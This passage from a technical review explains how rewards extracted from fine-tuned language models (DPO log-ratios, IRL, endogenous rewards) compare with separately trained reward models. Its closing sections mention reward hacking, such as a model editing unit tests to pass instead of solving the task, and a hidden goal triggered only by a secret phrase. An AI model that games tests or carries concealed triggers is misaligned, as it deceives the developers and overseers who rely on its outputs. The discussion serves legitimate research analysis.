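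They also argue that repeating the procedure gains nothing. The retrained policy is already optimal for the extracted reward, so it is also optimal for the new reward extracted from it. This is correct if the first round finds the exact optimum without a KL penalty. With a penalty, each round sharpens the policy further. In the example with β = 1, a second round that takes both its reward and its reference from the first round's result would raise "yes" from 94% to 99.6%. The sharpening stops only when one response has all the probability. Their practical advice may still be sound, though, because repeating the procedure adds no information about which answers are correct.

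### Gains from random rewards

The mathematics results are hard to interpret because they come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which improves even under rewards that contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained this model with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with unreliable graders, reports that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. The endogenous reward raised MATH-500 accuracy by 4.4 points. The starting scores and prompts may differ between the two experiments, so the gains are not directly comparable. Still, an improvement on this benchmark is not enough to show that a reward is informative.

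Researchers disagree about why random rewards help. *Checking the Checkers* describes one explanation based on clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning algorithms that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Clipping can favor tokens that are already likely, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tends to reason in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing the policy's entropy. If this is right, random rewards could unintentionally have an effect similar to that of the endogenous reward, which is designed to make likely responses more probable.

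Another explanation is that the model saw the test problems during pre-training. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this with newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. The quality of the reward did matter on these problems. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards led to a rapid collapse.

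Other researchers attribute the effect to the general strength of the starting model and report gains outside the Qwen family. The evidence is mixed. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse in the original experiments. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) finds that coin-toss rewards can reinforce useful behavior that the prompt brings out. In its experiments, replacing an OLMo-2 model's math questions with random tokens led to sharply different outcomes depending on whether the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

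The endogenous reward may still be informative. However, the experiment did not include a run with random rewards and otherwise identical settings, which would separate the reward's effect from the effect of training itself. All five benchmarks are also older than the model, and *Checking the Checkers* warns that such benchmarks can make any reward look useful. Repeating the experiment with new problems and another model family would address both concerns.

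### Subtracting an earlier checkpoint

Li, Vu and colleagues deal with length bias differently. Their method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, compares the finished SFT model with an earlier version of itself:

1. Fine-tune a pre-trained model on demonstrations, and save the checkpoint from halfway through.
2. Freeze the halfway checkpoint and the finished SFT model, and make a further copy of the SFT model to train.
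3. Let this copy write responses to the prompts in the same dataset.
4. Give each token the reward log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s).
5. For each token, add up the rewards from that token to the end of the response, and change the token's log-probability in proportion to this sum.

The last step is to train the model with REINFORCE, an early reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't need a value network. A value network would be hard to train here because the total log-probability of the remaining text varies greatly with its length.

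In the example with the short and long answers, suppose the halfway checkpoint gave each token a probability of 0.4 in the short answer and 0.8 in the long one. The rewards are then 1.1 for the short answer and 5.9 for the long one. Extra tokens no longer always lower the reward, because a log-ratio can be positive.

Without the checkpoint, the reward can push a policy toward ending its response at once. If the end-of-sequence token is the likeliest next token, continuing costs at least as much log-probability as stopping, and every later token can only add to the cost. Li, Vu and colleagues confirmed the problem by removing parts of their method. They fine-tuned four pre-trained models on 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a dataset with many answers written by language models. They then trained each model further and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the SFT model. The table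 gives win rates over the SFT model on Arena-Hard, where 50% means no improvement:

| Model | Full method | Whole reward at the end | Soft values kept | No checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.6% | 52.9% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 60.7% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 56.0% | 48.1% |

Training on log π_SFT alone made all four models worse than before, so these models do not improve under just any reward. The experiments also start from pre-trained models in four families, so earlier preference training is a much smaller concern than with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The evidence that the reward itself matters is therefore stronger here than in the mathematics experiment, although a run with random rewards would still be a useful control.

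The full method also beat SPIN and GSIL, two other ways of improving a model using only demonstrations. On Arena-Hard with LLaMA, SPIN won 53.3% of comparisons with the SFT model, and GSIL, which is based on self-imitation, won 56.7%. On MT-Bench, the full method raised LLaMA's score from 5.74 to 6.01 out of 10.

Rewarding each token probably works better than giving the whole reward at the end because it makes training less noisy. A token cannot affect the rewards of the tokens before it, but giving the whole reward at the end credits it with those rewards too, which adds random variation without changing the expected update. The advantage of token rewards was about 11 points for Mistral and between 0.6 and 2.2 points for the other three models.

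The version that keeps the soft values gave a more puzzling result. Li, Vu and colleagues' formula for it leaves out the checkpoint, and they prove that such a reward gives the same expected update as log π_SFT alone. It should therefore have the same length bias, but with LLaMA it won 59.3% of comparisons instead of 46.4%. Either the experiment did subtract the checkpoint, or clipping and other features of the training software broke the equivalence.

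The group also varied the checkpoint and got the best results with one from about halfway through SFT. An earlier checkpoint made the rewards large and noisy, and a later one was so similar to the final model that little signal remained. Since the reward reflects only the changes made in the second half of SFT, training on it exaggerates them. If the halfway checkpoint answers "yes" 70% of the time and the SFT model 80%, the optimal policy with a KL penalty of β = 1 toward the SFT model answers "yes" 87% of the time. If the expert says "yes" 80% of the time, this moves the policy away from the expert. Any benefit must come from the second half of SFT having moved the model toward answers that the judge rates higher.

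One such direction may be length. At every position, the log-ratio averaged over the SFT model's next-token distribution is zero or positive. Longer responses can therefore increase the expected reward of a policy that starts as a copy of the SFT model. Judge models often rate longer answers higher, and the group reports win rates without adjusting for length. Subtracting the checkpoint removes the penalty on long responses but may introduce a mild incentive to write them.

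The group illustrates the token rewards with a problem about a worker who earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for 5 hours of overtime. The researchers changed a correct solution so that it multiplied the overtime pay by 2.2 instead. The reward was low at the wrong digit and changed little elsewhere. As with the edited job offer in the DPO experiments, one planted error is too little evidence to show that the scores find mistakes reliably.

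They also prove that increasing the extracted reward by m increases the true reward by at least m minus 2H times the largest difference between the two rewards for any token. This guarantee is weak for the same reason as the error bounds. The extracted reward contains −log π_half, which can be very large for a token to which the checkpoint assigns low probability, so the largest difference will normally exceed any gain from training.

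The two groups seem to disagree about discounting. Li, Vu and colleagues tried discount factors from 0.93 to 1 and got the best results with no discount, whereas Li, Xu and colleagues used 0.93 and 0.95. This may be because Li, Vu and colleagues use a checkpoint to remove the penalty on length, after which a discount only weakens the signal from later tokens. The other method has no checkpoint, so it needs the discount to keep long responses from accumulating ever lower scores.

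### Correlation with task quality

Wulfmeier and colleagues measured directly whether extracted rewards reflect quality, and their results for plain SFT look very different from EndoRM's 70.2%. They let trained models respond to the prompts of entire validation sets, added up the extracted token rewards of each response, and calculated the rank correlation between these totals and a standard measure of performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reward orders all responses exactly as the measure does, and 0 would mean no relationship. They compared SFT with online IQ-Learn, the version of their regularized method that also uses responses sampled from the model:

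| Task | Measure | Online IQ-Learn | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing Reddit posts (TLDR) | ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Summarizing Reddit posts (TLDR) | ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| English-to-German translation | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Grade-school mathematics | Accuracy | 0.17 | −0.02 |

ROUGE and BLEU measure how many words or phrases a response shares with a reference text written by a person.

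The SFT reward had essentially no relationship with any of these measures. But this doesn't contradict the RM-Bench result, because the correlation compares responses to different prompts. As the cooking and legal questions showed, extracted rewards can get such comparisons wrong even when they rank every pair of answers to the same question correctly. Here is an invented example with two summaries of each of two posts:

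| Summary | ROUGE-1 | Log-probability | Soft value of the prompt | Extracted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1, better | 0.40 | −40 | 20 | −20 |
| Post 1, worse | 0.30 | −45 | 20 | −25 |
| Post 2, better | 0.20 | −60 | 50 | −10 |
| Post 2, worse | 0.10 | −65 | 50 | −15 |

The reward is higher for the better summary of each post, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But across all four summaries, its rank correlation with ROUGE-1 is −0.6, because SFT does not determine the soft values of the prompts.

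The offset may not be the only reason for the low correlations. Length affects the total log-probability, and posts that are hard to summarize may have less predictable summaries regardless of quality. The responses also came from the models themselves, whereas the RM-Bench pairs contain deliberate differences in quality. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also received preference training, while the SFT models here had learned only from demonstrations. Calculating the correlation within each prompt, across several responses, would show how much of the problem is due to the offset alone.

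Like the offline version, online IQ-Learn penalizes the squared reward, which fixes the level of the logits. It also applies this penalty to the model's own responses, which made up a tenth of the mix, while only the demonstrations receive the likelihood term. The penalty therefore pushes the rewards of sampled text toward zero, while the likelihood term favors keeping those of expert text higher. Including the sampled responses was important for consistent correlations on all the tasks. On the translation task, the correlation also rose as the penalty became stronger.

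The high correlation with ROUGE should be interpreted with caution, because a reward that learns to separate demonstrations from the model's own text will naturally be higher for responses that resemble demonstrations. ROUGE and BLEU measure a similar resemblance, since their reference texts are the same kind of text as the demonstrations. In mathematics, the reward's correlation with whether the final number was correct was only 0.17. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute this to the measure, which ignores the rest of the solution.

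More recent work suggests that contrasting expert responses with a model's own can also produce a useful reward for reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Reward Models from Expert Demonstration via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* trains a separate reward model adversarially, as GAIL does, to distinguish expert reasoning from the policy's. Using this reward to choose among sampled solutions improved accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points, and the more detailed versions of the reward could identify the first wrong step in a solution. The reward also transferred to other tasks and models. It requires further training, which the endogenous reward's main attraction is to avoid, but it is trained on examples of the mistakes it is supposed to detect.

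## How implicit rewards compare with separately trained reward models

DPO and an explicit reward model can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry loss. In theory, both can express the same preferences. In tests on new responses, the explicit model is usually more accurate than DPO's implicit reward. How the new responses differ from the training data affects the size of this gap and occasionally makes the implicit reward more accurate.

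### Accuracy on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward model from three chat models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Each run used one of three preference datasets: UltraFeedback, Anthropic's dialogues, or conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. The researchers then measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets, which included Reddit summaries and answers to questions written with the help of a web browser. The table averages their results over the three training datasets:

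| Base model | DPO, same dataset | Explicit, same dataset | DPO, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, neither the explicit reward model nor DPO's implicit one was consistently more accurate. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. DPO's accuracy there was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower in the worst case. Changing the dataset had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by about 10 points for explicit reward models and about 13 for DPO.

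Moving to another dataset changes both the prompts and the responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately with Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both cases.

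There were exceptions. After training on Chatbot Arena, the Gemma-2B DPO model was about 1 point more accurate than the explicit model on UltraFeedback. It also averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs for reward models, compared with 56.3% for the explicit model. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored higher on RewardBench, with 69.4% compared with 63.8%.

### Why synonyms can lose reward

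Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the difference to a dependence on particular tokens. Their analysis assumes that the hidden embeddings stay fixed and that training changes only the last layer. In an explicit reward model, this layer is a single vector u, and the reward is its inner product with h(x, y), the hidden embedding of the prompt and the complete response. One training step on a pair changes the reward of some other response y′ to a prompt x′ in proportion to

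⟨ h(x′, y′), h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l) ⟩

The reward rises if the new response's embedding aligns more closely with the preferred response's than with the rejected one's. Hidden embeddings tend to reflect meaning, so the new response can gain reward even if it shares no words with the preferred one.

The last layer of an implicit reward model has a separate vector for each token. Suppose a model learns to prefer the one-word answer "yes" to "no", and we then use it to compare "sure" with "nope". Training changes only the vectors for "yes" and "no", so the logits of "sure" and "nope" stay the same. Their log-probabilities may change because softmax divides by a different total, but both change by the same amount. The implicit rewards of "sure" and "nope" start out equal, so they stay equal throughout training.

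An explicit reward model can learn the difference between agreement and disagreement. In an invented example, the first dimension of the hidden embedding represents agreement and the second represents formality. The embeddings are (1, 0) after "yes", (−1, 0) after "no", (0.9, −0.5) after "sure" and (−0.8, −0.6) after "nope". The reward is the dot product of the embedding with a weight vector u. Training the model to prefer "yes" to "no" moves u in the direction of the difference between their embeddings, (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0). Adding (2, 0) to u raises the reward of "sure" by 1.8 and lowers that of "nope" by 1.6.

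Razin and colleagues prove a general version for one-token responses. On pairs of tokens that never appeared in training, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50%, counting ties as half correct. With enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every pair that the widest-margin separator of the training embeddings ranks correctly. The theorem does not guarantee that this separator is accurate, because that depends on how well the original network organizes its embeddings.

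With longer responses, training can even make synonyms of the preferred answer less likely. Suppose that after "The answer is" a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and "no" 0.1. Per unit of step size, an update that makes "yes" more likely raises its log-probability by 0.42, but lowers that of "certainly" by 0.48 and that of "no" by only 0.18. The synonym loses most because it was the most likely alternative. If the rejected response has "no" in the same place, the half of the DPO update that makes the rejected response less likely cancels this side effect. But preferred and rejected responses usually differ in wording long before they reach the answer, and then the effect remains.

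### Agreeing in other words

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected responses that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward model on 80 prompts, starting from four small language models. This time they trained the whole network, so the hidden embeddings could change.

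Both kinds of reward model ranked all the original responses correctly, including on 40 new prompts. The researchers then replaced the responses with paraphrases, using "My response would be certainly" and "My response would be absolutely" to express agreement, and "I lean toward not really" and "I lean toward nope" to express disagreement. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Changing β or the learning rate made little difference.

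An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so the implicit models had evidently learned a pattern that led them to prefer the wrong responses. They may have learned to lower the probability of "My" at the start of a response. Two of the four rejected training responses and both of the agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", but none of the preferred training responses do. A model that had learned this pattern would penalize the agreeing paraphrases. This supports the claim that implicit rewards depend on surface tokens, but it also means that other paraphrases might have given a less extreme result.

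Larger experiments on ordinary preference data show a smaller effect in most settings. Razin and colleagues trained six chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish, to change the wording but not the meaning. They also tested on pairs about mathematics and code, to change the subject. They then repeated the experiment with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. This time they used a different set of mathematics pairs to change the wording, and chat and code pairs to change the subject.

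| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording or language | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worse whenever the wording changed. After training on RewardMATH, they were nearly perfect on its own test pairs but close to chance on mathematics from another source. They were also about 11 points behind the separately trained models on UltraFeedback's own test pairs. Lin and colleagues did not find this gap on UltraFeedback, possibly because they trained on about 100,000 pairs. When a model is trained on only 2,000, the test responses will contain many more words whose effect it has not learned.

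When the subject changed, the implicit models trained on UltraFeedback were 10 points better than the explicit ones. It is unclear how general this advantage is. Lin and colleagues also tested UltraFeedback models on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which cover mathematics and code, and the explicit Gemma-2B model scored 83.0% while the implicit one scored 71.7%. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that other factors must affect generalization, and they leave to future work the cases where implicit rewards do better.

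Experiments ruled out two other explanations for the explicit model's usual lead. One was that an implicit reward uses the hidden embedding at every position, including positions where the meaning of the response is still incomplete, while an explicit reward uses only the last one. But explicit models trained on the embeddings at every position kept their advantage. The other was that the implicit reward includes a reference model, but removing it did not close the gap.

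The researchers also tested generative verifiers, which also compute reward from token probabilities. They always use the probability of "Yes", so the response affects the reward only through the hidden embedding. As the theory predicts, the verifiers handled paraphrases about as well as explicit reward models did.

### Results on a 2026 benchmark

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether reward models can adapt to what a particular user wants. Zhou and Li started from 1,097 requests and had language models write four responses to each in different styles. Language models then wrote a more specific prompt for each response that made it the most suitable of the four. For example, the responses to a request to define armed robbery included a terse legal definition and a long, casual explanation. The new prompts included one in which the user is preparing legal documents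 and another in which the user is planning a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model has to prefer a different response for each prompt.

The table gives results for four of the 24 reward models in the benchmark. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the suitable response scores higher than an unsuitable one, so guessing would give 50%. Picking one of four responses at random would find the best one 25% of the time.

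| Reward model | Type | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |

Skywork's model had the highest pairwise accuracy of all 24, and the two DPO models were not far above chance. Skywork's model scored nearly 15 points higher than the Tulu DPO model, but the two have different base models and training data, so this is not a controlled comparison. The two Tulu models are a closer comparison because both are based on Llama-3.1-8B. The explicit reward model leads by about 7 points, though differences in training data could account for some of that gap.

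The benchmark may also be unusually hard for a log-ratio. A language model that follows instructions makes a casual answer more probable when the prompt asks for one, and the reference model already does this. Dividing by the reference probability removes that part of the judgment and leaves only what DPO changed. EndoRM, which uses log-probabilities without a reference model, reached 61.3% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the underlying model is different. (Li also led the work that introduced EndoRM.)

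All the responses in *RMGAP* had to pass a quality check, so the benchmark mainly measures how well a reward model can judge whether a response's style suits the prompt. The DPO models' low scores therefore don't necessarily mean that they would be equally poor at telling good answers from bad ones. Zhou and Li also caution that language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and that their study did not test whether a higher score leads to a better policy after training.

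### Why a separate reward model can help

If an explicit reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO, using it to train a policy should bring no advantage. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove this under idealized conditions. Suppose that the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards. Maximum likelihood then selects the same reward whether we fit it directly or through the policy's probabilities. Reinforcement learning turns the explicit reward into its optimal policy, which is the policy that DPO would have found. The proof assumes that every stage reaches its exact optimum and, when there is a reference model, that the networks can represent the best policies. (A misspecified network can break this equivalence.)

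Training on newly sampled responses usually works better in practice, although in theory sampling them should not help either. The reward model that labels these responses gets all its information about people's preferences from the original comparisons, and processing data cannot add information to it.

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. They compared ordinary DPO, trained on human comparisons of summaries, with an online version in which the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, an explicit reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Both versions used the same starting model, loss and settings, and the reward model had learned from the same human comparisons. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether the researchers used all the human comparisons or only a fraction of them.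 Online training also improved a policy that had already been through ordinary DPO, without any new human labels.

The researchers tested simpler explanations for the gap. Running ordinary DPO for twice as long did not close it, so the number of training steps was not the cause. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, though it should have helped if extra samples simply made the optimization easier. Online training still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries, which counts against the explanation that explicit reward models benefit more from varied data.

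They also measured the accuracy of three kinds of reward on held-out comparisons. The explicit reward model was the most accurate, followed by a reward based on log-probabilities without a reference model, then DPO's log-ratio. The order was the same when each reward was used to choose the best of many sampled summaries. A more accurate reward would explain why online training works, but not why the explicit reward is more accurate.

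Swamy and colleagues' proposed answer is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, the reward can be a short rule, such as reaching the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to specify which way to go at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model can learn the rule from a limited number of comparisons, and reinforcement learning can then find the directions. DPO has to learn the directions from the comparisons. The log-ratio of a token is an advantage, which depends on everything that could follow the token, so expressing the reward through the policy does not make the task easier.

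If this explanation is right, online training should stop helping when judging a summary is no easier than writing one. The researchers tested this in two ways. When summaries could be only two words long, online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. When the labels came from ROUGE-L, which counts words shared in order with a human-written summary, it brought no improvement. Judging by ROUGE-L requires having the human-written summary, which could be copied as the answer, so judging is no easier than writing.

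Another possible explanation for the second test's result is that the reward model could not learn ROUGE-L for new responses, because it never sees the human-written summary. Razin and colleagues' theory would also predict this result, because ROUGE-L rewards particular words, so an implicit reward's sensitivity to particular words is not a disadvantage. The test with two-word summaries is harder to explain this way, because their theorem about unseen tokens applies even to single-token responses.

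Experiments that varied the size of the reward model provide more indirect evidence. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose among summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging summaries does not require a very complex function.

### Verifying without being able to generate

Razin and colleagues dispute part of this explanation. They accept that a difference in difficulty between judging answers and writing them could explain why one training method produces better policies than another. But they argue that it cannot explain why implicit rewards are less accurate, because a model can have an accurate implicit reward without being able to write correct answers.

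The proof starts from any reference model, multiplies the probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. This gives every correct response an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one. At β = 0.1, a margin of δ = 0.5 requires a factor of about 148. If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the new model solves it about once in 7 million. Its implicit reward separates correct from incorrect responses perfectly, even though it almost never generates a correct one.

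They then tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one becomes very difficult as the network grows. Each training pair contained a valid route and an invalid one through the same ten points. After training on 1,000 pairs, the implicit reward of Pythia-1B ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. The implicit model produced no valid routes when it had to write one for each network in the training and test sets.

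The proof shows that a suitable policy exists, whereas Swamy and colleagues' claim is about how many comparisons it takes to learn one. The experiment does test learning, and the implicit model needed no more data than the explicit one. But it used a single artificial task in which a response is wrong if it uses even one nonexistent connection, while judging a summary requires weighing many qualities. The two explanations are also compatible. A reward that depends on each token's probability has more to learn from the same data, and its errors may show up mainly on words that were rare in training.

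### Using a DPO model to label its own responses

A DPO model's own log-ratio can still be a useful reward when it is less accurate than a separately trained reward model, because it requires no extra training. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to produce new training data. The model writes several responses to each prompt, its implicit reward selects the best and the worst, and another round of DPO trains on these pairs. This method raised length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by more than 8 percentage points for the models they tried, without outside feedback.

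The selected responses needed a correction for length, because log-ratios tend to add up to more over the model's longer responses. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for each token:

r̂(x, y) − α|y|

They choose α so that the preferred and rejected responses have about the same average length. They also mix in some of the original preference data, so later rounds don't depend entirely on the model's own judgments.

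It may seem surprising that a policy can improve by training on a reward for which it is already optimal. But it is optimal only relative to the old reference model, and the new round normally uses the current policy as its reference. Ignoring the length penalty, suppose that the new labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the implicit reward and that β stays the same. The exact solution is then

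π_new(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp( r̂(x, y)/β ) = π_ref(y | x) · ( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )²

This is the policy that the original reward would have produced with half the β. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, training raised the probability of B from 0.30 to 0.60, and a second round would raise it to about 0.83. Moving further in the same direction helps if the implicit reward is mostly right and the first round did not move the model far enough. It also amplifies any bias in the reward, which is why the length correction matters.

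Swamy and colleagues found a similar benefit without further training. Using a DPO model's own log-ratio to select the best of several summaries the model had written improved the win rate, although a separate explicit reward model made better selections.

The same was true when Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new responses for two further rounds of DPO. They started from Gemma-2B and trained both rewards on UltraFeedback, then measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval against GPT-4:

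| Source of labels | Original model | After DPO | After one more round | After two more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Explicit reward model | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |

Labeling with the model's own reward added 1 point, while labeling with the explicit reward model added nearly 4. Most of each gain came in the first extra round. In this experiment, training an explicit reward model on comparisons the developers already had helped more than another round of self-labeling.

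## What an extracted reward shows about a model's training objective

A developer can use a reward that ranks responses well without knowing where it came from. An inspector, however, has a finished model and wants to know what its developers trained it toward, perhaps because the developers haven't disclosed this or because training may have had effects that nobody noticed.

Suppose a developer wants thorough answers and collects preference data in which labelers chose the longer answer 80% of the time. After DPO, the word "objective" could refer to any of four things:

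- the intended objective, which is thorough answers
- the training objective, which is the DPO loss on these particular labels
- the extracted reward, β log(π/π_ref), which the inspector computes from the finished model
- an internal goal, meaning an outcome that the network represents and uses to choose its tokens, if it has one

Knowing one of these often tells us less about the others than it seems to:

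| From | To | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | Training objective | No, because the labels may favor something else |
| Training objective | Extracted reward | Roughly, for responses like those in the data, if training went well |
| Extracted reward | How training changed the model's probabilities | Yes, exactly |
| Extracted reward | What the labels favored | Only as a hypothesis to test |
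| Extracted reward | Internal goal | No |

An extracted reward can provide stronger evidence against a developer's claim about training than for it. Suppose a developer claims that DPO taught a model to prefer cautious medical advice, but the cautious answer has the lower implicit reward in 450 of 500 new pairs. Either the labels did not favor caution, or the model did not learn a preference for it that generalizes to these pairs. If the cautious answer instead has the higher reward in 450 pairs, the labels may have favored caution or something else that the cautious answers share, such as a recommendation to see a doctor.

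An extracted reward does not reveal a model's internal goal. For example, one network might plan the whole answer and pick each token to carry out the plan, while another is an enormous table of texts and next-token probabilities. If the two assign matching probabilities to every response, their extracted rewards are identical. A goal can also have almost no effect on the rewards an inspector measures, for instance if the model acts on it only when a secret phrase appears and the inspector never tries that phrase.

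### Whether models pursue reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model to get reward, but Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it generally does not produce agents whose internal goal is reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

Turner's example is an agent whose trainer presses a button whenever the agent puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the agent later works out that the button causes these updates, it could try to press the button itself. Turner sees no reason to expect this, because training has never strengthened computations about pressing buttons.

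In reply to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in training, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the policy that maximizes reward, but they require far more exploration than is realistic, because an agent that tried every possible action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

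The best reply starts from limits that Turner acknowledges. In a note added in 2023, he restricted the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives without learning to predict the results of actions. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the essay, the pseudonymous writer gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. For instance, a program that searches through possible moves and picks the one with the highest predicted reward is designed to maximize reward.

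Turner's restricted claim covers language models trained with PPO, but pre-training has already exposed these models to text about tests, graders and reward functions before reinforcement learning begins. If training then covers many kinds of tasks, a habit of working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them, whereas a habit specific to writing sonnets doesn't help with solving mazes. Turner concedes that a broad curriculum could strengthen reward-focused computations in this way, and that he had not analyzed the effect of pre-training.

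Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what the developers wanted, seems to support this reply. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that modifies unit tests instead of solving the programming problem. Such a model might be aiming for a passing grade, or it might have edited a test by chance, received a reward and developed a habit. Its behavior would differ between these two cases only in situations unlike training, for example when editing a test no longer affects the grade.

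DPO trains the model with a loss and no reward signal. Turner similarly argues that a loss changes a network's computations without necessarily giving it the goal of reducing that loss. *Two notions of a goal* also distinguishes how training shapes an agent from how the agent chooses actions. In a deployed model that has stopped learning, only the choice of actions continues.

### Recovering a known reward

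Researchers can test whether IRL recovers a training objective by training a model on a reward they chose and then trying to infer that reward. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Insights from the Inverse* with two Pythia models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters, that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on Anthropic's dialogues. They trained the models with PPO to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward.

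They then used maximum-margin IRL, which looks for a reward that separates good behavior (here, non-toxic sentences) from bad (toxic sentences) by as wide a margin as possible. The reward was a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model. When the reward scored a toxic sentence above a non-toxic one, the loss multiplied the penalty by 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one. They used 1,500 sentences for fitting and 500 for testing, half of them toxic.

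The recovered rewards classified 84.2% of the test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. The researchers also trained new models on these rewards and measured how likely they were to continue a set of risky prompts with toxic text:

| Model | Before PPO | Original reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

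The new models therefore behaved much like the originals. But when the first round of PPO had gone badly, the recovered reward for the 70M model was only 50% accurate, and training on it raised the toxicity rate to 16.5%. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest from this that IRL could help detect failed training.

But these experiments don't show that IRL can discover an unknown objective. Sorting the examples by toxicity supplied the objective in advance, and an inspector who did not suspect toxicity would not have known to sort them this way. The table also shows that PPO hardly changed the toxicity of the 410M model, yet the reward recovered from it was more accurate than the smaller model's. Much of the accuracy probably came from the sorted sentences and the larger network's better embeddings, not from what PPO had taught the model.

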